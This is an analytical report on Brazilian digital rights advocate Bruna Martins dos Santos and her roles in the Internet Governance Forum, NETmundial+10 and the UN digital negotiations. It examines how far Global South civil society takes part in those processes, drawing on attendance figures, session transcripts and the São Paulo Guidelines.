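# Bruna Martins dos Santos on Global South participation in internet and AI governance forums

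## The forums and Martins dos Santos's roles in them

Bruna Martins dos Santos (listed in some records as "Bruna Santos") is a Brazilian digital rights advocate. For about a decade she has worked in the international meetings where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy, since 2025 for the human rights organisation WITNESS. She has repeatedly spoken there about who gets into these meetings, who sets the agenda, and whether people from the Global South have any effect on the outcomes. "Global South" here means Africa, Latin America, most of Asia and the Pacific; some organisations prefer "Global Majority". The forum that comes up most often in her career is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that makes no binding decisions.

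### A forum without powers

At the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, governments disagreed over who should control the internet's core functions. They left the dispute unsettled and asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a new forum, the IGF, for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue". Greece offered to host, and the first IGF met in Athens in 2006.

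The governments in Tunis gave the forum twelve tasks, most of which involve discussion: debating public policy, exchanging information, identifying new issues and, "where appropriate", making recommendations. One task was to strengthen the engagement of people from developing countries in internet governance. Under the same text, the IGF has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution, takes no part in the internet's daily technical operation and produces nothing binding. Any influence it has is indirect and depends on people taking arguments made there to ministries, company boards or UN negotiations.

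The forum was also temporary for twenty years, and the UN General Assembly extended its mandate in 2010 and 2015. Member states adopted the outcome of the twenty-year review of WSIS, known as WSIS+20, by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* made the IGF a permanent UN forum and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for it, but did not give it decision-making powers. It also said that "measures are needed" for more effective participation from developing countries, which is close to what governments had asked for in Tunis.

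The terms "multistakeholder" and "multilateral" recur in all these texts. In a multistakeholder process, governments, business, the technical community and civil society (non-profit organisations, campaigners and users' groups) all take part directly. In a multilateral process, governments negotiate and decide, and at most they consult the others. The Tunis text describes the IGF as both, which shows how little the governments had agreed on. In practice the IGF works as a multistakeholder forum, while the UN negotiations that decide its future are multilateral. NETmundial+10, an April 2024 meeting in São Paulo, produced guidelines for multistakeholder processes. Its *Final Report* (2024) records that the organisers' questionnaire included a common complaint about consultation, that there is "often no transparency on how these inputs are taken into account" once states begin to negotiate.

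### Who makes the programme

Because the IGF makes no decisions, the main way to influence it is to shape its agenda, which is the job of the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG). The MAG's terms of reference, in the IGF's *About the MAG*, provide for about 50 members, with about 40 per cent from governments and the rest split roughly equally among the other groups. The UN Secretary-General appoints members for one year and normally renews them for two more, depending on how much work they have done. They serve as individuals and are unpaid, though some can claim travel costs. Former host countries keep a standing seat.

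The IGF's *MAG 2024 Members* lists 40 people besides the chair, more than half of them from Global South countries. Seven of the 40 are from civil society, including Martins dos Santos.

Most of the programme starts as proposals from outside. Organisations can propose workshops and other sessions. The MAG also holds two open consultations before each meeting, where anyone can comment on the previous IGF and suggest themes for the next. For 2026 the IGF set out a selection in three stages:

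1. The secretariat removes proposals that fail minimum conditions. Among other things, a proposal needs three provisionally confirmed speakers, and it has to list a moderator and two speakers who will attend in person.
2. MAG members individually grade what is left on topic, content, policy questions, the plan for engaging people online and in the room, and diversity. The average of their grades is the score.
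3. The MAG meets to balance the programme. It can rescue a promising proposal with a low score by asking the proposers to revise it.

Competition for places is stiff. For 2025 the MAG chose 51 workshops from 400 proposals, by the IGF's count, or about one in eight.

The condition about attending in person means that three people must be able to travel before anyone on the MAG reads the idea, which is harder for a group without a travel budget. The diversity criterion works against this disadvantage, since a panel from several regions should score better. But a well-funded organisation in Europe or North America can satisfy it by inviting southern speakers to a session it has already designed.

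The host country's representative co-chairs the MAG (a Saudi official did so in 2024). The host also helps provide the platform for online participants and controls who can enter the country to attend in person. At consultations in June 2026 on the next meeting, which Kenya will host in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December, participants welcomed the hosts' attention to visas and online participation, according to the IGF's summary.

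### The groups that work all year

Between annual meetings the IGF's work goes on in three kinds of group.

People with a common interest form and maintain dynamic coalitions themselves. According to Digital Watch's *Dynamic Coalitions Main Session*, the founders avoided the term "working groups" because they wanted something that sounded more open. The coalition on data and AI governance, for example, has a Global South focus. According to the IGF's *Dynamic Coalition on Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance (DC-DAIG)*, it was proposed in April 2023 at a Latin American school on data governance, where participants agreed that there was no suitable venue for the discussion they wanted.

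Best practice forums collect experience. In Digital Watch's *BPF gender and digital rights* (2021), Wim Degezelle, a consultant who supports several of these forums, said that one of them aims to look at how different parts of the world handle a problem so that they can learn from each other.

Each policy network examines a single policy question over the year through consultations, expert discussions and written recommendations, according to CADE's *IGF 2026 preparations begin as MAG approves four policy networks*.

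The MAG selects best practice forums and policy networks, but not dynamic coalitions. The form for proposing a forum or network asks for at least two facilitators, one of them a MAG member. The IGF (2026) announced that in 2026 the MAG received more than 60 proposals for year-round work and approved four policy networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. MAG members also broadly supported merging best practice forums into policy networks, so the two may not remain separate.

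Martins dos Santos has worked in one best practice forum and one policy network, both kinds of group that the MAG approves. The best practice forum on gender began in 2015 with online abuse and later covered subjects such as the needs of refugee and indigenous women. The IGF (2020) transcript shows her opening its November 2020 session as one of its co-coordinators, and she was on its coordinating team again in 2021. The Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation, launched in 2022, deals with the risk that the internet will split into separate parts. She was a co-facilitator by October 2023, according to the IGF (2023) transcript. The IGF's 2024 renewal proposal, *Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation*, lists her as the facilitator from the MAG, and its 2025 proposal lists her as a "community co-facilitator". Neither the IGF's biography of her, *Martins dos Santos, Bruna*, nor the longer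 career outline on ICANNWiki mentions a dynamic coalition.

A facilitator can steer such a group's questions, choice of speakers and drafting of papers. The MAG can still decline to renew the group, and the fragmentation network is not among the four for 2026.

### Being in the room and having influence

People who work on these forums often distinguish presence from meaningful participation, which means having some influence over the agenda and the result. Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on digital rights and development, made this distinction at a July 2025 session on the Global South in digital governance. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Defending Our Voice* (2025), Chami says that "presence does not always translate into meaningful participation, even if presence is achieved". Chami judges participation by who sets the agenda and whether what people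 say shapes what others do.

Chami also gave an example of how people can lose an argument even when they are included in the discussion. The discussion starts with "democratic and accountable" public infrastructure and drifts towards "open and interoperable" infrastructure. The second phrase leaves out accountability, though it sounds like a technical version of the first.

The same problem came up in November 2022, when activists from Asia, Africa and Latin America met in São Paulo at the offices of the research group Data Privacy Brasil. In *Voices from the Global South*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2023) report that some of them described a "reactionary trap", in which organisations from the Global South are invited to comment only after others, mostly in the Global North, have defined the issue. Comments at that stage do little to set the agenda, however many people make them.

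Before any of this matters, people have to get there. The usual list of barriers has four items:

- **Money.** Entry to the IGF is free, but participants have to cover travel and accommodation, as ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, warns in a guide for civil society. The IGF offers some travel support.
- **Visas.** A speaker with a place on the programme can still fail to get into the country. Derechos Digitales' *Contribution to the open Consultation about the WSIS Forum 2026 event programme* (2026) is a recent request by a Latin American digital rights group for help with both travel and visa costs.
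- **Language.** Speakers at the July 2025 session raised this too. Working in a second or third language is a disadvantage in any meeting, and probably a worse one when the wording of a text is at stake.
- **The number of forums.** Several processes discuss the same issues at the same time, and a small organisation cannot follow them all.

Bioni and colleagues give figures relevant to the last of these, which suggest how a small staff can run out of people. They interviewed ten activists and one consultant in December 2022 and January 2023. On average, the organisations in the sample did six of nine kinds of work, such as research, campaigns and public education. The interview form listed seven international institutions that such an organisation might want to follow, from the IGF to the World Trade Organization, and left space for more.

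However, the study covered only ten activists, six of them Latin American. The researchers chose people who already had links to international networks and left out organisations that had never been to events like the IGF. The study therefore describes the difficulties of people who managed to take part, but cannot show how many others stayed away because of costs or visas.

### A career in several forums

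Martins dos Santos started in government. ICANNWiki, a volunteer-edited encyclopedia of internet governance, lists her as working in Brazil's foreign ministry from 2009 to 2011, its justice ministry until 2013 and then two offices of the presidency until 2016. At the justice ministry she supported the legal analysis and online public consultation for the Marco Civil da Internet, the internet rights law that Brazil passed in 2014. Several biographies also credit her with contributing to the 2018 data protection law, but give little detail on what she did. Junior legal staff do not decide what goes into a law, but they can influence the advice given to those who do and the wording of consultation questions.

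She then moved to research and civil society. ICANNWiki lists her as co-coordinator of the Internet Governance Caucus, a civil society network that developed around WSIS, from May 2017 to May 2019. She may have stayed longer, since the same page also describes her as "current" co-coordinator alongside posts she took up later. A coordinator helps members agree on joint statements and so has some influence over what civil society asks for, but has no vote in any UN body.

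Of her roles, the one at ICANN came closest to rule-making. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the domain name system, and its GNSO Council manages policy for generic domains such as .com and .org. Martins dos Santos represented non-commercial users on the council. She was a councillor at the time of ICANN's 81st meeting in November 2024, according to the biography ICANN published for the meeting. Councillors vote on policy recommendations. Unlike the IGF's output, these recommendations bind the companies that run and sell domain names if ICANN's board adopts them.

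She joined the MAG in 2022, according to the IGF's *MAG 2022 Members*, and was in her third one-year term in 2024. Members grade workshop proposals, debate themes and help organise the main sessions. This is the kind of agenda-setting power Chami had in mind, although each member shares it with dozens of others and the IGF takes no decisions. Under the 2026 rules, MAG members also cannot propose workshops themselves.

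In 2024 she also sat on the executive committee of NETmundial+10. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, 2024) listed her under civil society. The executive committee designed the questionnaire that contained the complaint about consultation, then drafted the text that participants debated in São Paulo (CGI.br, *NETmundial+10 publishes the outcome document preliminary version*, 2024). Writing the first draft is an advantage because everyone else has to argue for changes to it.

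That year she was global campaigns manager at Digital Action, a campaign group. She worked on its campaign to protect the many elections of 2024 from online harms, and raised the same concerns with the G20 and the European Parliament. Campaigners can choose what to demand of technology companies, but the companies can ignore those demands.

For part of 2024 she was on the MAG, the GNSO Council and the NETmundial+10 committee while also facilitating a policy network and holding a full-time post elsewhere. This suggests that she is well regarded. It may also mean that few people from Global South civil society have the time, funding and contacts to fill such seats, in which case the same people will keep filling them.

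She is policy and advocacy manager on the technology threats and opportunities team at WITNESS, according to the organisation's *Bruna Martins dos Santos*. In that post she can shape what WITNESS submits to governments and UN bodies, including on AI. The submissions state the organisation's positions, and are evidence of her own views only where she has made the same argument herself.

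## Who takes part in the Internet Governance Forum

The Saudi government hosted the 2024 IGF in Riyadh from 15 to 19 December. On 18 December, Martins dos Santos spoke on a panel about good practice in multistakeholder processes. Near the end, she said of civil society, "My stakeholder group is one that's not present this year", then softened this to "present in much smaller numbers", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #209 Multistakeholder Best Practices* (2024). She also said she missed her colleagues from Latin America, and told first-time visitors that the forum is normally much livelier.

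She asked those who select future hosts to consider participants' safety and comfort, and whether the choice would leave part of the community less present. She did not name a particular danger or criticise the Saudi hosts directly.

### Attendance in Riyadh and Norway

The table compares participants in Riyadh with those at the previous meeting, in Kyoto, and the following one, in Lillestrøm, Norway, in June 2025. It uses the breakdown that the IGF publishes for each meeting (IGF, 2023, 2024, 2025). For Norway, the IGF's chart and text give different numbers, and the IGF doesn't explain the difference. The chart is probably more reliable, because it matches the IGF's own comparison with 2024 almost exactly.

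| Share of participants (%) | Kyoto 2023 | Riyadh 2024 | Norway 2025 (chart) | Norway 2025 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 16 | 48 | 27 | 35 |
| Civil society | 24 | 12 | 32 | 34 |
| Private sector | 37 | 25 | 19 | 14 |
| Technical community | 14 | 7 | 15 | 10 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 7 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Africa | 8 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Asia-Pacific | 57 | 50 | 16 | 11 |
| Western Europe and others | 20 | 16 | 50 | 63 |

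Martins dos Santos was right on both points. Civil society's share of participants halved in Riyadh, and the Latin American and Caribbean share fell by more than two-thirds.

Some of the fall in civil society's share, however, reflects the growth in government attendance. Governments went from 16 to 48 per cent of participants, which would have shrunk every other group's share even if the same people had come. Among non-government participants, civil society fell from about 29 per cent in Kyoto to 23 per cent in Riyadh, a much smaller drop than in its share of all participants.

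The Latin American figure is more reliable, because the drop remains when the host region is excluded. Kyoto and Riyadh are both in the Asia-Pacific group. Among participants from outside that group, the Latin American and Caribbean share fell from about 16 per cent in Kyoto to about 4 per cent in Riyadh. The same calculation for Norway, excluding Western Europe, gives 16 to 18 per cent. The region therefore recovered to roughly its Kyoto level, but it still made up less than a tenth of all participants on either set of Norwegian figures.

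Registrations fell by a quarter between Riyadh and Norway, from 11,749 to 8,833. If the published shares apply to registrations, the number of civil society participants still doubled, from about 1,400 to at least 2,800, and the number from the Latin American and Caribbean group grew from a little over 200 to at least 500.

Brazil was a partial exception. The IGF lists it fourth among the countries with the most people on site in Riyadh and fifth in Norway. If those lists are in order of size, Brazilians made up a large part of the small Latin American group in Riyadh, and very few people came from the rest of the region.

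None of this shows why people stayed away. They may have feared for their safety, but the journey from Latin America to Riyadh was also long and expensive, and the meeting fell in the week before Christmas, while the Norwegian meeting was in June. The Nairobi meeting this month has a different host but falls on almost the same dates as the Riyadh meeting, so its attendance figures may help distinguish between these explanations.

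Flavia Alves of Meta, who was on the same panel, said her group was "also not too present here". The private sector's share of participants had fallen since Kyoto. The host country probably does not explain the shortage of companies, because the share fell again in Norway.

### Choosing a host

The best argument for moving the forum around is that the host's region supplied at least half the participants at each of the three meetings in the table, so a permanent home would give one region that advantage every year. A new host also brings in new people. In Riyadh, 64 per cent of participants said it was their first IGF, compared with 36 per cent in Norway. Many of the newcomers were probably local, but people in the Gulf have as good a claim to attend as people in Norway.

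Funding is another reason to keep the pool of possible hosts large. The forum operates outside the UN budget and depends on voluntary contributions, so it needs governments willing to host it, and every extra condition reduces their number.

The MAG's working group on strategy, which Martins dos Santos then co-chaired, faced this problem on a call in January 2026. According to the IGF (2026) summary, participants noted that requiring hosts to be flexible about visas might reduce the number of candidates, and they left it to the IGF secretariat to weigh the two concerns. Anja Gengo of the secretariat agreed that these factors are often beyond the UN's control. The group also removed a line from its draft that would have favoured UN venues and their host countries. Martins dos Santos is not on the call's attendance list, so the outcome does not indicate her view. Two weeks later, the secretariat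 had three serious candidates for the 2026 meeting (IGF, 2026).

With only three candidates to host, a strict safety rule could leave very little choice. But Martins dos Santos asked for safety and likely absences to count in the decision, not for a fixed list of acceptable countries, so hosting could still rotate. Considering these factors would also put some pressure on governments that want the prestige of hosting. A visa condition would count against European countries too, since many people in Africa and Asia have difficulty getting European visas.

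People who cannot or will not travel to the IGF can join online. Martins dos Santos counts remote access as part of what makes the IGF open, with the proviso "given that the remote participation is working". In her own session, Manal Ismail, of Egypt's telecommunications regulator, tried to speak over the link, but the room could not hear her. The moderator, Anriette Esterhuysen, asked her to type instead, and technicians fixed the sound later in the hour.

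Online attendance grew from over 2,800 people in 2024 to over 6,000 in 2025, but the IGF's lists of the main countries people connected from include no Latin American country in either year. The number of remote hubs, where local groups gather to follow the meeting, fell in Latin America and the Caribbean from about six in 2024 to one in 2025, based on the IGF's percentages. Time zones probably made it harder to take part online, at least for the Riyadh meeting, where morning sessions took place in the middle of the night or around dawn in Brazil.

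Travel funding helps more directly, though on a small scale. The IGF gave travel support to 130 people for the Norwegian meeting (IGF, 2025), fewer than 4 per cent of those who attended in person. The secretariat is also restarting its fellowship programme this year (IGF, 2026).

### The shared microphone

In Riyadh, Martins dos Santos also made a positive case for the IGF. She described its method as "ensuring everyone has a say and has a microphone above all". She said the forum's value comes from hearing "people from the Pacific, from Brazil like me, or Tanzania", who bring different training, experience and opinions to the same questions.

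She argued that civil society in particular needs a multistakeholder forum because it would not otherwise get a seat. Governments talk to business because money is involved, she said, and they have their own reasons for talking to engineers, but "there's literally nothing that obliges governments to go to end users". She pointed to Brazil's internet rights and data protection laws, which she said stakeholders convened by the parliamentary rapporteurs had discussed and helped to write.

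Martins dos Santos said that the IGF is not a regulator and that people should not judge it as one. She was replying to an audience member, Lina, from the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground, who had said that only lawsuits, the threat of fines and severe damage to reputation seem to make technology companies change. Lina said companies knew about harms to women and children for years but waited for European regulation to force changes, and that the Global South does not benefit from those changes.

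That reply is fair, but if the forum only convenes people, an absent group loses a chance to persuade rather than a vote, so less is at stake. Isabelle Lois of the Swiss communications office suggested a way to make that chance worth more. Each IGF produces "messages" that summarise what participants said, and Lois wanted governments and others to bring these into regulatory discussions. An absent group would then also be missing from the summary used in those discussions.

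Martins dos Santos said that "this doesn't work" unless every group takes part. She applied this to companies, academics and governments as much as to her own side, saying there is no multistakeholder model "where we don't like one of them". Taken literally, her condition was met in Riyadh, where every group had some people present. Her argument needs each group to have enough people present, but she did not say how many would be enough.

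Esterhuysen proposed a different test, drawn from the São Paulo Guidelines. Organisers should first define the issue, then work out whom it affects and bring those people together. For a discussion of online gender-based violence, that would mean inviting Meta, feminist organisations, data brokers, regulators and defenders of free expression. This test is easier to apply than a demand to include everyone, and it shows when a panel has the right mix of sectors but the wrong people. It also gives considerable power to whoever defines the issue.

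### The network on internet fragmentation

Martins dos Santos had more direct influence over who spoke in the Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation. She co-facilitated it from 2022 with Sheetal Kumar of Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation. The two presented a draft framework at that year's forum. In the IGF (2022) transcript Kumar explains how they arrived at it. They took things that people already call fragmentation, such as shutdowns, laws that keep data inside a country and alternative root servers (rivals to the internet's central directory of names), and asked people in webinars and a survey whether each one really qualified. The framework sorts the problem into three parts:

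- **User experience.** The network still functions, but some people cannot reach what others can, for instance because a government has blocked a service.
- **The technical layer.** The common systems for names, addresses, routing and encryption no longer fit together worldwide.
- **Governance and coordination.** The bodies that set standards and policies work apart from each other, or at cross purposes.

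Several of the 2022 speakers brought experience from the Global South. Nawal Omar of Research ICT Africa described Sudan, where the authorities blocked social media for 68 days during protests, cut off the internet for 36 days in mid-2019, and cut it off again for more than 24 days after the 2021 coup. They had also shut it down during school exams. Tulio Andrade, from Brazil's foreign ministry, questioned the framework, asking whether the organisers had in mind a user in Silicon Valley or one who can only get online at a public school. He thought a focus on individual experience could leave out social and economic rights.

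Andrade's objection matters because a definition determines which problems count. A framework about the internet breaking up does not easily cover people who have never been connected, because they have not lost any access.

The governance part of the framework is the most relevant to participation, although the network did not begin with it. Kumar introduced governance as a theme running through the other two parts. Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society illustrated it with a technical example that he called very theoretical. If the system for allocating addresses split, two networks could end up with conflicting claims to the same address.

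In its vision document, published by the IGF (2024), the strategy working group argued that creating a new forum for every new technology duplicates work, makes the processes less inclusive and results in "many countries and regions of the world being underrepresented". In Riyadh, Martins dos Santos added a political reason for creating new forums, saying that some member states have always wanted separate or exclusive discussions.

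In its renewal proposal for 2025, published by the IGF, the network planned a report on what had changed since governments promised in the Global Digital Compact to cooperate against internet fragmentation. It also planned a framework for a monitoring mechanism with measurable indicators. It was to present the report at the June forum in Norway.

It had produced more modest results by then. According to the IGF's summary of the Norwegian meeting, participants identified several worrying trends, including governments' growing readiness to treat shutdowns and censorship as normal tools. They advised the network to concentrate on specific risks instead of everything at once. The IGF scheduled the written output for November.

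At an online meeting in September, summarised by the IGF (2025), the network was still discussing how to make its case. Christian Dawson of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, said lawmakers often do not accept warnings about fragmentation, and recommended talking about trade losses and security risks instead. Alexandre Costa Barbosa, a researcher, defended digital sovereignty (a state's capacity to build and keep its own digital infrastructure) as a response to US companies' dominance in data processing. The two men disagree about whether state control is mainly a threat or partly a solution, and a Global South audience would probably include people on both sides.

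The IGF says that people outside the forum also use the framework. That vocabulary may well outlast the network itself.

### The strategy group's proposals

The working group on strategy advises the MAG on how the IGF should change. *Beyond Permanence* (2026), a paper that grew out of one of its webinars, lists Martins dos Santos among the co-chairs for 2023 to 2026. She has since left that position, and the IGF now names three other people as co-facilitators. The group's documents are collective work, so she helped to draft them but might not have written the same things alone.

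The vision document of October 2024 made seven proposals. Five were for the MAG:

1. Put regular discussion of the IGF's own future on the programme.
2. Set up a track to follow the Global Digital Compact.
3. Build closer relations with the other institutions that came out of WSIS.
4. Decide whether to become custodian of the São Paulo Guidelines.
5. Review whether the year-round groups are working.

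The other two were for the WSIS+20 review to affirm a broad reading of the IGF's mandate, possibly with a new name such as "Digital Governance Forum", and to strengthen the secretariat's place in the UN's coordination group on the information society. None of the seven deals with visas, travel costs or the choice of host. Two months later, Martins dos Santos raised safety in Riyadh as a point of her own before going on to the group's list.

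In May 2025 the group divided up its work and assigned her two papers, according to the IGF (2025) summary. One was on the forum's mission and long-term contribution, and the other was a statement to the presidency of the UN General Assembly calling for the IGF to become permanent.

That September the group discussed a paper on improving the MAG. Martins dos Santos wanted it to cover "spaces for improvement within the IGF" as a whole, in the words of the IGF (2025) summary. Her co-chair Amrita Choudhury agreed, but pointed out that the secretariat had asked specifically about the MAG. By December another co-chair, Chris Buckridge, was making much the same point as Martins dos Santos, that the MAG's working methods could not be separated completely from the rest of the IGF (IGF, 2025).

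The co-chairs' next draft, "Strengthening the IGF", took the wider view and also raised a possible space for dialogue among governments. According to the IGF (2025) summary of the 18 December discussion, some participants feared that a formal track for governments would divide the forum into silos, while others noted that governments from developing countries in particular want clearer ways to take part. The choice is awkward for anyone concerned with the Global South, because the same reform could bring in more southern officials and leave southern campaigners talking among themselves.

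The outgoing 2025 MAG could not take formal decisions, which delayed the work, so in February 2026 the working group agreed to help merge its draft, a paper by another working group and a survey with 14 responses into advice for the next MAG. Martins dos Santos volunteered to help outline the group's plan for the year. In March, Buckridge spoke of an "implementation gap" in earlier reforms, which were recommended but not followed up, according to the IGF's *MAG Working Group on Strategy (WG-Strategy)* (2026). He proposed that the group track what happens to each recommendation. Two weeks later, Martins dos Santos suggested that it also support the recommendations of a forthcoming expert meeting, according to the IGF's *MAG Working Group on Strategy (WG-Strategy)* (2026) summary.

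The IGF is now permanent, as the group wanted, but many governments and organisations had also asked for that, and the group's statement may have made little difference. The MAG's 2026 reorganisation of the year-round groups fits the group's fifth proposal, but nothing on record shows that the vision document caused it.

The rest had made less progress by the spring. The forum kept its name. Titti Cassa, another co-chair, had thought in September 2025 that it was the wrong time to propose changing it. Buckridge and Esterhuysen observed in March 2026 that the IGF was not really present in many of the activities following up on the Global Digital Compact. The proposals on host selection were still advice to a MAG that the UN had not yet appointed.

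## How UN negotiations consult civil society

Governments decide the IGF's future at the UN General Assembly, where campaigners have no vote and often no seat. In 2024 and 2025 Martins dos Santos tried to give outsiders more influence over such negotiations. She helped run NETmundial+10, criticised how governments negotiated the Global Digital Compact (GDC), a UN agreement on digital policy, and endorsed a list of requests about the WSIS+20 review.

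### How participants wrote the São Paulo Guidelines

The first NETmundial, held in Brazil in 2014, adopted ten principles for internet governance processes, including transparency, accountability and low barriers to entry. The final statement of its 2024 sequel, NETmundial+10, reaffirmed these principles but said that nobody had fully implemented them. The São Paulo Guidelines explain how to implement them.

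NETmundial+10's executive committee, which included Martins dos Santos, held a two-week online consultation starting on 1 April 2024. It received 154 valid contributions, according to the event's final report, and used them to prepare a draft. On 29 and 30 April, 422 people in São Paulo and others online debated the draft. The final statement is dated 30 April.

Respondents ranked twelve possible guidelines and put first the idea that organisers should give participants the information, resources and skills they need. Of the 154 respondents, 62 also said current processes fail to do this. It became the first guideline in the final text, which added that organisers should be "mindful of power asymmetries". If they are not, according to CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024), seating trillion-dollar companies beside marginalised communities can produce superficial or even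 manipulative results.

There are thirteen general guidelines, followed by twelve steps for anyone running a process:

1. Define the issue, considering the perspectives of everyone it affects.
2. Identify those people and groups.
3. Engage them throughout, for example with surveys and workshops.
4. Publish full information about the process and its aims.
5. Make sure that marginalised groups can take part on fair terms.
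6. Help the different groups to discuss the issue with each other.
7. Draft an outcome from those discussions and consult the wider community on it.
8. Revise the draft, and report how you considered the comments and why.
9. Involve all the relevant groups in the decision.
10. Put the final text to the wider community, with some way for people to object if it goes against their interests.
11. Set up ways to carry out the decision and hold people to their commitments.
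12. Monitor the results and adapt.

At the Riyadh workshop, Anriette Esterhuysen gave an example about content rules and gender-based violence that shows how the definition of an issue affects who is invited to discuss it. Her guest list included free expression advocates, because any rule about content might restrict what people can say. An organiser who defined the issue only as women's safety could easily forget to invite them.

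Step 8 would require governments to explain why they reject a comment, in response to the complaint that they ask for comments and never say what they did with them. The statement recommends the same for UN negotiations, along with a public timetable, records of dissenting views and ways to take part in languages other than English. EFF, a US digital rights group, thought the recommendations could help civil society in the negotiations on a UN cybercrime treaty.

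The guidelines are not binding and include no measure of how well a process has followed them. The statement suggests that the IGF might develop one. Isabelle Lois of the Swiss communications office still saw them as "some sort of litmus test" for processes that are multistakeholder only in name. Digital Watch's machine-generated summary of the workshop attributes the phrase to Martins dos Santos, but the transcript shows that Lois said it. Martins dos Santos called the guidelines a "how-to" and said they were meant to address the gaps participants had seen in the GDC process.

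### How well NETmundial+10 followed its own steps

The meeting gave civil society an unusually equal position. Each group queued at its own microphone, as a civil society participant recalled in Riyadh. (The speaker was evidently Esterhuysen, although Digital Watch's transcript merges the passage with Flavia Alves's remarks.) Many more civil society members wanted to speak than there were turns, so they used a WhatsApp group and a shared document to agree on priorities.

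The drafting was less open. The IGF's strategy working group discussed the process two days after the meeting, according to the IGF (2024) summary. Nigel Hickson of the UK government was concerned that the organisers had finalised the text without sending participants a revised draft. Wout de Natris, who had attended online, said the drafters had not followed up on his interventions. Jorge Cancio of the Swiss government, another member of the executive committee, replied that not sending a revised draft had been intentional and was the only way to do it.

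Martins dos Santos defended the result as rough consensus, which lets a text go forward even if some people still disagree with parts of it. She said the committee had not forgotten or left out any input, even if some of it did not reach the text. That may be true, but at that point participants had to take the committee's word for it, which step 8 is supposed to prevent. A two-day meeting leaves little time for another round of comments, and the organisers could have asked for less in the guidelines or allowed more time for the text.

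She also pointed out that 15 governments had attended. That is fewer than one in twelve UN member states, and Esterhuysen said very few of the 15 were from the Global South. Other groups also had few southern participants. De Natris thought the lack of dissent was a weakness, because the countries likely to disagree had stayed away. Their absence probably made the text easier to agree on and easier for other governments to ignore. Martins dos Santos wanted Brazil's government to promote the text among diplomats.

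The statement calls for a more transparent choice of host country that takes account of human rights and fair conditions for attendance. Martins dos Santos helped to draft this position and repeated it eight months later, in December, when she raised the choice of host at the IGF in Riyadh.

### Briefings on the Global Digital Compact

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. During the negotiations, outsiders could speak at consultations, which were separate from the talks between governments. According to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) summary, the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group and Leadership Panel spoke at a consultation in late April, and the UN did not webcast a session for states on 2 May.

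Martins dos Santos co-moderated a session at NETmundial+10 where two speakers criticised this arrangement. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global challenges for the governance of the digital world* (2024), Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society said that only governments were now considering the text and that everyone else would only get briefings. Jennifer Chung of DotAsia, which runs the .asia domain, said that separate consultations fragment the discussion. With separate consultations, a campaigner also can't answer a government's objection and may never learn what it was.

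On the strategy group's call, Martins dos Santos was worried because some of the states' proposed amendments referred to IP addresses and domain names. ICANN and other non-governmental bodies coordinate these, so a UN text about them could lead to more government control. She was also concerned about how transparent the negotiations would be and said the group should ask for transparency.

At the Riyadh workshop, held after governments had adopted the GDC, Martins dos Santos said that in her personal opinion processes like it had presented "a rather serious risk for the way we do things at the IGF". She meant its bottom-up method, in which everyone can speak. If governments take the same subjects into their own negotiations, the IGF can matter less even if it stays as open as before. She wanted a balance between the multilateral and multistakeholder models, and said that "one should not overcome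 the other".

Alves, who represents Meta at international organisations, made a similar complaint, saying the GDC should have had more participation from companies, engineers and civil society, and more transparency about what happened to their comments. She contrasted it with the ten-year review of WSIS in 2015, when outsiders were in the room and could comment on a draft of the final document. If Meta also felt excluded, the formal process did not favour business as much as Martins dos Santos's argument might suggest, though a company that size has other ways to reach governments.

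Esterhuysen was more positive. She had heard many people call the GDC one of the most inclusive processes ever run from within the General Assembly. It had frustrated her too, but she had seen the diplomats leading the talks take on a lot of extra work to bring in outside views. "It was imperfect, but there was a serious attempt," she said. She and Martins dos Santos could both be right, because Esterhuysen was comparing the GDC with ordinary UN negotiations and Martins dos Santos was comparing it with the IGF.

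Esterhuysen also said southern governments have reason to be cautious about an open process, because many already feel weak beside richer states in global negotiations and would have to deal with companies and campaigners as well. More openness could help southern civil society while making negotiations harder for southern diplomats.

Manal Ismail of Egypt's telecommunications regulator described how governments can get used to openness. When she first tried to attend ICANN's committee of governments, the door was locked. The committee later opened some of its sessions, then all except the drafting of its final communiqué, and eventually the drafting too. Live interpretation helped, as did sending out topics in advance, which let officials consult at home before speaking for their country.

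The GDC did less damage to the IGF than Martins dos Santos had feared, at least in its wording. An ICANN representative noted in June 2025 that the GDC names the IGF as the primary place to discuss internet policy, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #20 WSis+20 High Level Event 2025 Ocp Special Briefing* (2025). But governments also used the GDC to create a new dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, although NETmundial+10 had urged them to strengthen existing bodies instead.

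### What outsiders asked of the WSIS+20 review

In May 2025 a coalition published eight requests about how the UN should run the WSIS+20 review, in Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20 Five-Point Plan Follow-up* (2025). The document lists 74 organisations as supporters. Martins dos Santos is listed as an individual supporter with her WITNESS job title, but WITNESS itself is not listed. Her endorsement shows that she agreed with the requests, but not that she wrote them.

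| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A liaison for outsiders in the UN's economic and social department | No clear evidence; two IGF staff went there temporarily to help with the review |
| One website for the whole process | Met, at least for drafts and comments |
| Help on that site with visas, travel money and internet access | No clear evidence |
| A chance to comment on every draft, with at least seven working days | Possible for the early drafts, not for the last three |
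| Consultations that suit different places and time zones | Largely met |
| A report on each draft explaining how officials dealt with the comments | No clear evidence |
| The right to observe negotiations, and time to speak | No clear evidence |
| A role in the final high-level meeting | No clear evidence |

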